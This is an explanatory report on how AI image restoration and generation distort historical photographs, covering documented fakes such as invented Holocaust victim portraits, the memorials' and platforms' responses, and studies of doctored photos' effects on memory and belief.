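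TeReDiff, which the same researchers built, improved reading at every level of damage. It reads the text while it restores the picture and uses its reading to guide the next steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, object that such a system can magnify an error, because a misread word becomes an instruction to draw that word clearly. At each step, their alternative estimates which lettering is likely to come out wrong, steers those areas towards a conventional, blurrier enlargement, and sharpens everything else. This raised the share of recognised text that was correct by up to 17.68 percentage points, depending on the restoration system.

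This method has the drawback of leaving some words blurred, although a visible gap is arguably an advantage in a historical document. Its detector was trained on labels that put words the restorer left illegible in the same category as words it invented, even though only the invented words would deceive a reader.

Hu and colleagues also point out that restoration models make mistakes on fonts, scripts or layouts missing from their training data. Old typefaces and the crowded pages of nineteenth-century advertising may well be among these. A model trained on modern shopfronts could easily mistake the English "long s" for the similar-looking f.

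When people ask AI editors to change the wording of a poster or advertisement, mistakes occur both in the new text and around it. *InternVL-U* (2026) reports that models replacing text frequently also alter faces, materials and background structures. *TextSculptor* (2026) found that several openly available editors kept the background fairly well but got the requested words wrong. *TextEditBench* (2025), a set of 1,400 test cases, lists poor legibility among the common failures. A match between the scan and the rest of an edited advertisement is therefore little evidence that the new text is right, and vice versa.

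### Objects, clothing and settings

Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, counted the most serious changes to a scene, which included added objects, badly distorted shapes and content that no longer agreed with the input. They tried 12 prompts on 35 images, and six of the prompts asked the model to preserve the original content or structure. Nano Banana 2 made a serious change in an average of 2 of the 35 images (about 6%) without that request and 0.5 (about 1.4%) with it. In one picture the model added something like flames, and elsewhere it coloured a black-and-white image.

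Wording that asks for preservation probably helps, but some of the unwanted colouring may have come from requests that mentioned colours. All six requests without the preserving wording did so, compared with only one of the six that included it. The count also leaves out smaller errors, so a missing brooch might not have been counted, even though it could be the detail that identifies a sitter.

The same request can also give different results. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the restorations three times and found that average quality hardly changed, but on difficult pictures the colour of a main object or the structure of the scene sometimes did change. Comparing several runs can expose some invented details, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a detail is accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

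Some tools go beyond repair and build new scenes from old photographs. *Towards Archival Engagement With AI* is an exploratory study of Skybox, which makes surrounding panoramas, and two video tools, LTX Studio and DeeVid. The researchers used these tools to process 33 historical photographs from an Arizona Historical Society digital exhibition, *Tucson 250+: Where We Live, What We Do, and Who We Are*. They then assessed the results for fidelity, coherence, authenticity, engagement and representational accuracy.

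Skybox often produced historically inaccurate scenes when a picture included people and markers of their identity. LTX Studio was more visually consistent but depicted its subjects with subtle distortions. DeeVid's results were stable, though it changed the photographs only in limited ways. The study concludes that all such tools currently need substantial human oversight to meet archival standards.

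Part of the difference may come from how much each tool has to invent. A panorama includes what stood behind the photographer, and the photograph contains no evidence of that. DeeVid may have avoided errors mainly by attempting less. LTX Studio's subtle distortions could cause an archive more trouble than Skybox's obvious ones, because staff would be more likely to miss them and show them to visitors.

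The study used 33 pictures from one exhibition, so it can't establish general error rates, and its findings apply to particular versions of three products. Its criteria can also conflict. People or movement added by the tool may make a scene more engaging, but they reduce its fidelity. An archive that adopts a similar rubric should report the five scores separately, because an attractive picture could get a high total despite a serious error.

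### Colour

The colours added to an old black-and-white photograph usually cannot be checked, so people tend to judge them by how they feel. *ai colorization rabbit hole* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, describes giving several tools the same prompt and concludes that they were not interchangeable. Krea Edit's version felt cinematic, while Seedream 4.5's felt "historically grounded". These are reasonable descriptions of mood, but a picture with the muted palette of its period can still show a green dress as blue.

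The same post gives the usual argument for colouring, that a well-coloured face makes the person seem closer in time. Museums and archives have used coloured photographs to draw attention to their collections, and colourisers stress that they create a new image and leave the original alone. Riggs rejects much of this defence in *Past Caring*.

Riggs discusses an 1863 studio portrait captioned "Isaac & Rosa, Slave Children from New Orleans", which abolitionists sold to raise money for education. A coloured version that was popular on Reddit in 2022 had lost the caption and some of the edges, and it showed Rosa with white skin, brown hair and blue eyes. The original photographer seems to have overexposed the portrait slightly to emphasise how pale she was, so the colouriser exaggerated an existing bias. Commenters discussed the sexual violence of slavery, and a couple worried that viewers would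 take Rosa for an enslaved white girl, but none mentioned Isaac.

Riggs uses cases like this to argue that colouring reinforces a habit of treating white experience as universal. Colourisers choose their subjects from archives that already favour some people over others. They describe the result in terms of empathy and care, which draws attention away from who made the photograph and why. AI tools add another source of bias through their training data. DeOldify, the free software that made automatic colouring popular from 2018, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures from the internet. Many of ImageNet's labels for people were racist or sexist.

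The argument is strong on selection and on what happens to captions, but less conclusive on whether software gets skin colour wrong. Much of the evidence concerns people working by hand in Photoshop, and offensive labels do not in themselves show that a program makes faces too pale. Researchers could test that directly by removing the colour from photographs of people with many different skin tones, recolouring them with the software and measuring the errors.

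The Reddit thread also partly supports the defence, because the coloured portrait led people to discuss slavery and their own mixed-race families. Riggs accepts that such discussions happen but says they are rare. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because colour can make a viewer feel closer to a photograph while giving a false idea of the person in it. A caption and a link to the original would address part of Riggs's objection, but not the part about whose photographs get coloured.

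### Moving pictures

Old film was harder to restore than old photographs in Yin and colleagues' test. The researchers treat an average of at least 2 out of 4 for overall quality as acceptable. Nine of the 20 models reached that level on film, compared with 13 on black-and-white photographs. The scores came from still images, so they don't cover errors that appear only in motion. If a model invents a slightly different pattern on a dress in each frame, every frame may look fine on its own while the dress flickers on screen.

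Models that fill in missing frames, like the ones Andreose and colleagues used on a 1911 film, can invent gestures that may go unnoticed because the movement is smooth.

Documentary makers also use AI to sharpen archival footage. One popular product, Video AI from Topaz Labs, is a suite of more than 30 models. Cizek reports in *Detail Versus Fidelity* that the company's chief executive strongly advises against using it for forensic or medical purposes. The warning also applies to historians who want to identify a face or a badge in a crowd, because that is close to forensic work.

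The bias that Riggs describes can affect film too. *They Shall Not Grow Old*, Peter Jackson's 2018 documentary about the First World War, coloured archival footage, changed its speed and added newly created segments. Riggs reports that scholars criticised both the changes and the choice of footage. The official films centred on white British men, and the documentary gave those scenes new prominence without restoring the women and colonial soldiers they left out.

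Animating a still portrait requires more invention than any of these, since one photograph does not record how the sitter moved. In *Reflections on Generative AI*, Coddington, who edits the Civil War portrait magazine *Military Images*, is optimistic about animation and expects it to make people more curious about the past. It may, but that would not show whether a soldier held his head the way the animation depicts.

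### Which errors shrink as models improve

A better model can avoid errors when the evidence is still in the scan. Margaret Thompson's brooch was visible in the original, so a model that follows its source more closely will keep it. The same is true of a legible headline or a large, clear face. Sun and colleagues compared Nano Banana 2 with four specialist restoration models on small faces, and its results were the closest to the undamaged pictures on all three measures. Its predecessor ranked 19th of 20 overall in Yin and colleagues' test, which suggests progress, although the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

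No matter how good the models become, they will still make errors when the scan doesn't contain the missing detail, such as the colour of a dress in a black-and-white print or a surname that has worn away.

Better models also make the remaining errors harder to see. The older restorers that Yin and colleagues tested left pictures too smooth and never added too much detail, so viewers could see what was missing. Newer ones sometimes add wrinkles, railings or whiskers. Software that rates image quality is a poor safeguard. When the researchers compared such programs' rankings with those of their raters, the best existing program reached only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In Sun and colleagues' test, the request that three such programs scored highest also produced the results furthest from the originals.

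People are easily misled too. Sun and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the overall visual quality of restorations by five models, and Nano Banana 2 got the highest average rating. The raters preferred sharp, detailed pictures and seldom marked one down for shifted colours or an altered background. Sun and colleagues hadn't asked them to check for accuracy, but people who restore family photographs usually don't check for it either.

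## Which altered or invented historical images have passed as genuine?

An inaccurate restoration does little harm while its maker keeps it with the scan and can tell them apart, but it misleads people once someone presents it as the original. Fact-checkers, journalists and museums have documented many such cases, along with "old" photographs that have no original. These cases show how false pictures come to pass as genuine, but not how often it happens. They also make fakes look easier to catch than they are, because most were discovered when somebody noticed a mistake, and a careful fake that nobody has questioned would not be among them.

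### Real items that someone altered

On 10 August 2026 an X user posted a colour photograph of children at their desks with their hands together, captioned "Morning prayers before milk. England, 1944." The original is a black-and-white photograph in the Imperial War Museums' collection of Ministry of Information pictures. It shows pupils of Fen Ditton Junior School in Cambridgeshire saying grace before their mid-morning milk.

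*Real 1944 Photo Is AI-Enhanced, Colorized* (Thompson, 2026), a Lead Stories fact check, compared the original photograph with the colour version. The cups on the desks differed from one another in the original, but in the colour version they were all white, with the rolled edge of a disposable paper cup. Sunlight had overexposed the children in the back row, leaving only blurs, and the software gave them facial features. It also sharpened the lettering on a wall poster without making the words more readable. These changes could mislead someone researching the cups used for wartime school milk, or someone trying to find their grandmother in the back row.

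Thompson also ran the colour picture through Sightengine, a commercial detector, which rated it 99% likely to be AI-generated. On its own, that result could have misled people into thinking the scene was made up, when the pupils, the desks and the prayer were all in front of the camera in 1944. The museum's copy showed how much of the picture was real.

The Autopian's *How This Old VW Ad Made Me Realize We Aren’t Panicked Enough* describes a version of a 1971 Volkswagen advertisement that an Instagram account posted. The original draws on a brochure that helps people date a Beetle by changes in its design. In the Instagram version, the layout, typeface and photographs looked right, but the small print had become nonsense, with "brake brames" in 1958 and "seat beaks" in 1960. The writer already knew the advertisement, found a genuine copy and published the two together.

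Nobody has established why the altered version exists. Several readers of the article guessed that someone had used AI to enlarge or sharpen a poor scan, which would fit the way such tools distort small lettering. Another reader noticed that the year 1960 seemed to appear twice. That kind of error is more dangerous than an obvious one like "seat beak", because a wrong year in clean type could lead someone to misdate a car.

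An exhibition about local working life opened on 1 May 2026 at a museum in Liyang, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. It included a photograph of a gravestone with a label dating it to the 1980s. A social media user pointed out that the characters on the stone were twisted and hard to read, and objected to the museum showing AI-generated pictures. The museum withdrew the photograph in June, 张 (2026) reported in *溧阳市博物馆一张展出照片被指系AI生成 文旅部门人员回应* for the Chinese outlet Jimu News.

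The city's culture bureau blamed the trade union federation that had organised the exhibition. It said the federation had used AI to repair scans to make them look better on display, and that the repair had distorted the writing. One federation employee knew nothing about it, and another said it was "not AI". A museum employee knew that someone had processed a blurry photograph but didn't know how, which a log of changes is meant to record.

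The museum employee also said the other photographs had no similar problem. That may be true, but the bureau's explanation seems to apply to the scanned photographs in general. If the federation repaired a street scene or a portrait the same way, there would have been no mangled inscription for visitors to notice.

Family photographs often have no public original to check against. Jen Shaffer, a professional genealogist in Minneapolis, discovered that a stranger had used AI to alter photographs of her grandparents dramatically and had uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website of memorial pages for the dead. She tells the story in the podcast episode *AI-Altered Family Photos* (Taylor, 2026). Shaffer was unusually well placed to object because they were her own grandparents, but a distant cousin who finds the page in 20 years may have nothing to compare it with and may copy the faces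 into another family tree. Taylor and Shaffer also discuss altered photographs on FamilySearch and Ancestry, two of the largest genealogy sites.

In 2021 Vice published portraits of prisoners from Security Prison 21 in Phnom Penh, where the Khmer Rouge held and tortured people from 1975 to 1979. The Irish artist Matt Loughrey had coloured the portraits and added smiles. An article in The Conversation describes the outrage that followed on Twitter. Vice removed the portraits and apologised to the victims' families and to communities in Cambodia.

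Cambodia's culture ministry said the images affected "the dignity of the victims". Colourisers often cite dignity to defend their work. Marina Amaral, who colours registration photographs from Auschwitz, believes she is helping to restore the dignity of the people in them. One can accept Amaral's argument and still reject Loughrey's portraits, because adding a smile changes much more than colour. A prison portrait is evidence of how a captive looked in front of the camera, and a viewer who took the smile as genuine would draw false conclusions about the prisoner and perhaps about the prison.

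### Scenes that no camera recorded

In June 2026 a picture of a woman carrying a white man on her back spread on Instagram, Facebook and X. Captions described them as a Bengali woman and a British merchant in 1903. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'*, searched for copies from before that month and found none. A checking tool from OpenAI detected SynthID, an invisible watermark, which showed that the picture was made with the company's software. The man's hands were malformed, and his lace-up shoes were drawn in detail but had no laces.

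The caption was harder to dismiss because it came from posts about a different, genuine photograph. Anyone who searched for its words on Google would find that photograph, which dates from around 1903 and has been on Wikimedia Commons since 2013. A hurried reader could easily take these results as confirmation without opening the photograph and seeing that it is a different one.

Sources disagree about who appears in the genuine picture. The description on Wikimedia Commons calls the woman Sikkimese and the man a British merchant, while other posts have called him a French colonial administrator. One Instagram user apologised for sharing the AI image, but then said the real one showed a Burmese woman with a French colonialist, a claim Thompson describes as unverified.

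The X user who shared the fake wrote that the people who did this were now lecturing others about humanity. Critics of colonial rule could have made that point with the real photograph. Because the image was fake, with ropes that seem to cut into the woman's shoulders, anyone who disagreed could easily dismiss the point.

Other fakes also replace photographs that already exist. In 2024 a Facebook page called Past Perspectives posted pictures of Henry Ford in his first car, the Wright brothers at their first powered flight and several less famous people. Williams (2024), in *AI used to generate fake history photos*, a check for the Australian news agency AAP, compared them with genuine photographs:

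| Supposed subject | What gave the picture away |
|---|---|
| Henry Ford in his Quadricycle, 1896 | The car has a steering wheel, but the real one had a tiller; the man looks nothing like Ford |
| The Wright brothers' first flight, 1903 | The aircraft has the wrong shape and is on the ground, though the caption describes it as airborne |
| The Abernathy brothers with their motorcycle, 1913 | One boy has a right hand in place of his left, and the motorcycle is a later model |
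| The Noonan family of Massachusetts, 1920s | The father has three legs |

Past Perspectives had shared a genuine photograph of the Abernathy brothers less than three weeks before Williams's article appeared. A follower who trusted the page because of that picture would have had no warning that the next one was invented. The Noonans are also in the Boston Public Library's digital archive, so whoever ran the page was not filling a gap in the historical record.

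Some of the Australian pictures in *AI fakes distort Australia's past* (Driver, 2025) are harder to classify as altered or invented. One shows a boy astride Phar Lap, the country's most famous racehorse. It resembles a real 1931 photograph of Gerald Telford, the trainer's son, but in this picture the boy's shoes have Velcro straps, which did not go on sale until the late 1950s. Another picture, of a man painting the Sydney Harbour Bridge, is based on a 1945 photograph but has a different worker, a narrower girder and a changed skyline. It is difficult to tell from the finished picture whether someone edited the photograph or asked a model for something like it, but in either case there is an original for a checker to find.

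The Gallipoli picture in the same article has no known original. It supposedly shows an Australian or New Zealand soldier carrying a wounded Turkish soldier to safety in 1915. The wounded man has no left hand, and a second version shows his body strangely contorted. Peter Stanley, a historian of the campaign, said the uniforms were wrong and the helmet came into use only after the campaign. He called the picture a "contemptible forgery".

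The missing hand and the wrong helmet are both evidence against the picture, but image models already make fewer mistakes with hands than they did in 2024. Most viewers would never notice that the helmet is wrong for 1915, so that kind of mistake could survive in a picture with flawless anatomy. Stanley expects more convincing forgeries, and asked how soon someone would produce "previously unseen" photographs of a disputed event, such as the massacre at Coniston in the Northern Territory in 1928. A checker would have no well-known original to compare with those photographs.

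A fake can also start without any intention to deceive. A picture of a triple-decker train that supposedly ran in Australia in 1952 was an April Fool's joke. It was first posted on 1 April and gave that date for the train's first journey. Other accounts then shared it at other times of the year, when readers had no reason to suspect a joke.

AI video can also take the place of genuine images. DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026) describes a YouTube clip based on Joe Rosenthal's photograph of US Marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima in February 1945. The clip moves in on the men and shows their faces, which the photograph mostly hides. Attentive viewers can tell from a mark in the corner that it was made with Veo, Google's video generator. Bill Genaust, a Marine cameraman, stood near Rosenthal and filmed the flag-raising in colour, so DW is mistaken in saying that no authentic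 film of the moment exists.

### Invented portraits of Holocaust victims

In May 2025, journalists at Newsru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli site, noticed several Facebook pages that posted short biographies of Holocaust victims with portraits of impeccably dressed children. In Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), two fact-checkers describe finding nearly a dozen such pages. The posts mixed truth and invention in varying proportions.

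Some posts kept a real victim's name and story and replaced only the photograph. The Auschwitz Museum publishes victims' photographs and biographies on social media, and a page called 90's History copied the texts and added AI portraits. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes how the page replaced a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, whom the Nazis deported from the Netherlands in 1942, with a polished, stylised one. For Léon Gorfinkel, a French child who died in Auschwitz, the page invented a birthday party with a cake. Pawel Sawicki, the museum's spokesman, told the news agency AFP about a post that showed a Polish victim as an Asian man.

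Other posts kept little more than a name. The best known shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and calls her Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. According to AFP's report in Malay Mail, *‘Fantasy-land Auschwitz’* (2025), the Israeli remembrance centre Yad Vashem has a record of a girl of that name, but she lived in western Germany and died in the Sobibor camp. Provereno found several different portraits of a Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in 1928, but the two women with similar names in Yad Vashem's database were born in 1889 and 1909. A girl called Yvette Kahn does not appear in any of the victims' databases.

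Databases like these can show that a birthplace is wrong, but not whether a girl loved her tricycle or sang lullabies to her brother. Sawicki said the museum generally has no such information about victims' lives. The touching details that make the posts popular are therefore the hardest to disprove.

Living people can dispute false images of themselves. Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland who escaped the death camps as a child, told Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, that a Facebook portrait supposedly showing him at eight was not him. The portrait lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The post said he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Auschwitz, all of which was wrong. Kraus said of the story, "It is made up, but not totally." His family's train was on its way to Auschwitz when the bombing of a bridge diverted it.

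Olga Horak's grandson likewise said that a headshot said to show her at 18 was "absolutely not" his grandmother, and Eddie Jaku's son did not recognise his father in pictures of a boy identified as Jaku. Both survivors became well known in Australia, and Kraus has published a memoir, so the makers could have found accurate details.

Many pictures show whole scenes instead of portraits. The media scholar Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann examines one in Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth*. It shows a nurse carrying a smiling girl between barbed-wire fences while other women follow and look into the camera. A Facebook page called Threads of Time posted it on 17 January 2026 as a scene from Ravensbrück, the women's camp north of Berlin, and named the nurse as Elzbieta Kowalska. The landscape does not match the few surviving photographs of the camp, which include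 92 in an SS album from 1940 and 1941.

Ebbrecht-Hartmann also asks who could have taken such a picture. SS men took many of the genuine camp photographs, and their point of view is part of what historians study. A Nazi photographer would have had little reason to portray a prisoner as a heroine in a perfectly symmetrical composition. The picture looks convincing because it combines familiar symbols of the camps.

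One person commented under the post, "True story. Completely fake AI image." The story is doubtful too, since Ebbrecht-Hartmann found almost nothing verifiable about the nurse apart from repeated posts of the same tale. As with the picture from "1903", people noticed that the photograph was fake but did not question the text beside it.

### What the pages earn

The simplest explanation for most of these pages is money. Facebook pays some creators according to how many people view their posts and react to them. Provereno cites an estimate of $0.0065 for each like, comment or share and applies it to a post about Holocaust victims on 90's History:

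9,600 likes + 1,270 comments + 970 shares = 11,840 interactions

11,840 × $0.0065 ≈ $77

The rate is rough, and Provereno could not confirm that the page belonged to the payment programme. But a similar rate would explain why the pages published between 10 and 50 posts a day, since the pictures and captions cost almost nothing to produce. Martin Degeling, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told AFP that such earnings would not support anyone in Europe or the United States but that people in poorer countries could live on them.

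A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the pictures to creators in Pakistan who worked together closely. The owner of one account claimed to have earned $20,000 from social media, a claim the BBC could not verify. Fazal Rahman, a creator in the same Facebook groups, said he did not make Holocaust pictures and had not known what the word "Holocaust" meant. He estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could bring in $1,000 a month if it attracted viewers in rich countries, whose views he thought were worth eight times as much as views from Asia.

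Some people who make these images use Facebook pages that already have followers. The page 90's History once belonged to the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office. Another page still has the name of The Two Pennies, a pub in northern England. Clare Daley, who manages the pub's social media, told AFP that someone had hacked the account and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had done nothing about it. By July 2025 someone in Sri Lanka was running the page, which had 23,000 followers.

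The investigators disagree about how organised this is. Provereno found no sign of a single network and concluded that the pages were separate businesses that stole successful posts from one another. The BBC found a network of collaborators. Both findings may be right, because they cover different sets of pages, and people can exchange tips in a group without having a common owner. In August 2026 Summers found that most of the accounts posting about Australian survivors were listed as being in Pakistan.

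Makhortykh (2026), who studies AI and Holocaust memory at the University of Bern, points out in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that many makers of these pictures are anonymous and that their motives probably range from self-expression to profit to genocide denial. A denier can also use a picture that someone else made for money, so the maker's motive is a poor guide to the harm a picture does.

### What 100 posts looked like in the summer of 2026

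The most systematic description of these pictures is Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, published by the Neuengamme camp memorial in Hamburg. Possin analysed 100 AI-made posts about concentration camps that appeared on Facebook between June and August 2026. The posts came from 60 accounts, nearly all of them English-language.

Possin started by searching for Neuengamme, then added posts that Facebook recommended or that turned up in broader searches, while trying not to take too many from any one account. Possin stresses that the sample is not random, so its percentages apply only to these 100 posts and do not show what share of Holocaust posts on Facebook are fake. Some news reports include estimates of AI's share of everything on Facebook, but without a method that a reader could check.

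Most of the posts reached few people, with a median of 115 likes and a maximum of 2,307. A year earlier, the BBC had found fakes with tens of thousands of likes and shares, though a journalist looking for a story is more likely to come across the successful ones. At Provereno's rate, a post with the median numbers of likes, comments and shares in Possin's sample would earn about 80 cents. Someone who published 20 a day would make about $16, so the business can work without any popular posts.

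The table shows how often a viewer could have learned that a post was AI-made. Facebook allows photorealistic AI pictures but requires a label.

| | Pictures (50) | Videos (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta had labelled it as AI | 52% | 16% |
| It carried an AI company's watermark | 2% | 26% |
| It had no indication at all | 34% | 48% |

Even the last row makes the platform's labeling look better than it was, because Possin counted a post as having an indication if another user had pointed out the AI in a prominent comment. This happened under one post in five. If those comments are excluded, 56% of the posts had no label from either Meta or the account.

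The posts' subjects were surprisingly hopeful. A third of the posts showed prisoners helping or comforting one another, and 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators. Only 18% focused on the perpetrators, and 11% showed prisoners who were dead or badly injured. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Facebook's rules on violent images may partly explain this, since creators who depend on Facebook for income have good reason not to show corpses.

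### The memorials' letter and the platforms' replies

The Auschwitz Museum was the first memorial to protest publicly. In a statement on 22 May 2025, it condemned 90's History for copying its posts and attaching invented pictures. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) quotes the museum calling the pictures "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized". The museum rejected the idea that such pictures were a tribute to the victims.

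In January 2026 the museum explained its reasoning more fully in a statement that the British MP Onwurah (2026) reproduced. The museum wrote that people who see a photograph trust that a photographer stood in a real place at a real moment, and that AI images exploit this trust by imitating the look of photographs. "Camp photographs from Auschwitz are not illustrations; they are evidence," it said. It added that Facebook searches for "Auschwitz" were returning more and more invented pictures, and asked platforms to moderate and flag them.

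German memorials published an open letter to the platforms on 13 January 2026. In the English text, Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), they describe two motives for the pictures. "Content farms" want clicks and advertising revenue, while other makers want to dilute historical facts, blur the roles of victim and perpetrator, or spread revisionist accounts. The memorials do not object to AI as such, and say that it can be useful in teaching. They ask platforms to do five things:

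1. Act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Exclude the accounts that spread it from every payment programme.
4. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

The memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and Sachsenhausen were among the first signatories, as were the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution. By 27 March another 39 institutions had joined, including the Mauthausen memorial in Austria. Gedenkstättenforum's *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media-Plattformen* (2026) gives the full list with the German text.

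In the German version, the memorials object to "Verharmlosung", playing the crimes down, and "Verkitschung", turning them into kitsch. The English version has "minimising and trivialising", which loses the second idea. Possin's grateful prisoners and shared bread fit the complaint about kitsch much better than the one about playing the crimes down.

Of the five demands, excluding accounts from payment programmes most directly addresses the commercial motive. It would do nothing about people who spread fakes for political reasons, and it depends on the platform identifying the accounts.

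The museum's complaints to Meta in the spring and summer of 2025 had no visible effect at first. When the BBC sent Meta a list of pages that August, the company removed several, including some the museum had reported in June. A spokesperson said that the fake images did not break Meta's content rules, but that the pages had broken its rules on impersonation or on trading pages. By that reasoning, someone who built up a page honestly and under its own name could keep posting images of invented victims.

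No American company had answered the letter by 27 January 2026, according to the historian Iris Groschek of the Hamburg memorials in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026). TikTok told the memorials that it wanted to stop paying the accounts concerned and introduce automated checks. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed the call for labels and removals and reminded platforms of their obligations under EU law. Amateur Photographer reports that Meta later told German television that it had deleted some accounts for "unauthentic behaviour" and that AI-generated content was technically difficult to spot.

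Detection is probably difficult, but Meta labelled half of the pictures in Possin's sample, and Summers found that Meta's own verification tool identified the false portrait of Peter Kraus as AI-made. On 9 August 2026, more than a year after its first statement, the Auschwitz Museum was still calling for restrictions on such posts, which it said "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction".

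### Do the fakes help deniers?

The memorials worry about Holocaust denial partly because a fake can directly support a false claim. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, points to pictures of "well-fed prisoners" that suggest camp conditions weren't so bad. Sofia Thornblad, a museum curator in Oklahoma, told AFP about a TikTok video that claimed to show life as a prisoner in Auschwitz, with rosy-faced people and fairly comfortable bunks. The video could mislead viewers who had never encountered a denier, and it had more than 74,000 likes.

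The other reason applies even if nobody believes the fakes. Sawicki argued in May 2025 that if some victims turn out to be invented, someone may claim that the rest are too. Groschek similarly argues that invented pictures lead people to question the truth and so make denial easier. On this reasoning, fakes circulate widely, people learn that some of the pictures they have seen are fake, and they then distrust genuine ones too, or claim to because it suits them.

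Some evidence suggests that people have begun to doubt genuine historical images. Sawicki told the BBC that people had begun to comment under the museum's posts that a genuine photograph was AI-generated. The letter's signatories also write that users increasingly doubt authentic documents. These observations come from people who read such comments every day, but nobody has published a count, and readers can't tell from a comment whether its author sincerely doubts the photograph, denies the Holocaust or has just learned to be suspicious of old pictures.

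Another complication is that deniers dismissed genuine photographs long before image models existed. The evidence for the Holocaust includes Nazi documents, testimony, physical remains and the names in databases like Yad Vashem's, so exposing a fake portrait proves nothing about the genocide. Wagner links trivialisation and denial to the attitudes of some young visitors from parts of eastern Germany, but he also says far-right thinking dominates there, which would affect those attitudes with or without AI pictures.

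Still, the memorials are more likely to lose people who know little about the subject than committed deniers. A teenager who encounters it on Facebook has seen few genuine photographs and has no reason to know what Yad Vashem holds, so ten invented pictures could outnumber the real ones they have seen. Roland Meyer, a media researcher interviewed by DW, thinks fakes could displace authentic documents from the Nazi era partly because models produce what viewers expect to see. Genuine photographs are often blurred, badly framed or puzzling without an explanation.

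Whenever the museums publicly warn about fakes, they also tell people that pictures of Auschwitz may be fake, but silence would leave the invented victims unchallenged. When the Auschwitz Museum names a page and identifies the photograph that the page replaced, followers can at least see which of the two pictures shows a person who lived, which is more useful than general suspicion.

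## Do altered pictures change what people remember and believe about the past?

Psychologists were measuring the effects of doctored photographs on memory long before generative AI could produce them from a text prompt. In the best-known study, *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) altered photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a 2003 anti-war march in Rome. According to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, they added a crowd of onlookers to the picture of a lone man facing a row of tanks in Beijing, and riot police and a menacing, masked protester to the picture of the Rome march.

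*Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, a summary for psychology students, describes tests of 187 Italian students and then 112 people aged 50 to 84. Each person saw either the original or the doctored version of each photograph, then answered questions from memory. Among the students, 34% of those who saw the original Rome photograph said people had been injured at the march, compared with 67% of those who saw the doctored one. Older people who saw the doctored version were less willing to join a similar demonstration than those who saw the original. The crowd added to the Beijing photograph raised the students' estimates of how many people had been there, but it didn't change how violent or negative they thought the event was.

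Because the researchers assigned the pictures at random, the doctored photographs almost certainly caused these differences. It is less certain that they changed anyone's memory. A student who knew little about the Rome march could have treated the photograph as news and reasonably concluded from the riot police in it that some people had probably been injured.

That explanation works less well for people's own childhoods. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which adults saw a fake photograph of themselves as children on a hot-air balloon ride. After three interviews, half of the 20 participants had a complete or partial false memory of the ride. The interviewers had also guided them in imagining the ride, so the photograph was not the only influence. Stories can also create false memories without a picture. In another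 experiment, a quarter of participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, and a larger repeat put the figure at 35%.

### Fakes that nobody should have believed

A doctored photograph might influence people only because they think it is real. Nash tested this in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, using three experiments with a total of 594 British adults. A graphic artist added protesters and police to pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, two events with very little disruption.

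Some participants saw the genuine photograph, some saw a convincing fake, and the rest saw an obvious fake. The obvious fake of the torch relay carried a prominent note saying the image was Photoshopped. For the wedding, the artist deliberately did poor work, with figures of the wrong size and a police motorcycle missing its front wheel. Everyone then estimated how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The table gives the median answers.

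| Event | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, repeated with new participants | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When Nash combined the three experiments, convincing fakes raised people's estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious fakes raised them by 0.50. At that size of effect, a randomly chosen person who had seen a convincing fake would give a higher estimate than one who had seen the genuine photograph about 69% of the time. The figure for an obvious fake is about 64%, and it would be 50% if the fakes had no effect.

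Nash concludes that making the forgery obvious did not reliably reduce its influence. However, the warning note on the torch relay picture brought the median answer most of the way back to that of the genuine photograph. The combined difference between convincing and obvious fakes was 0.20, with a margin of error from no difference to 0.40. The warnings may well have helped a little, but they didn't remove the effect.

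One possible reason is that even a crude picture of protesters makes a protest feel familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for knowledge of the event. Another is that the picture brings to mind scenes from other protests. Nash tried to rule out a third explanation, that people were giving the answers they thought he wanted. In the third experiment, only five of 217 participants seemed to have guessed its purpose, and he excluded them.

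The effects were also narrow. Of the ten questions that Nash asked in more than one experiment, only those about protesters, arrests and violence showed any overall effect. Even the highest median estimate was 35 protesters per 1,000 people, with the other 96.5% of the crowd there to support the event.

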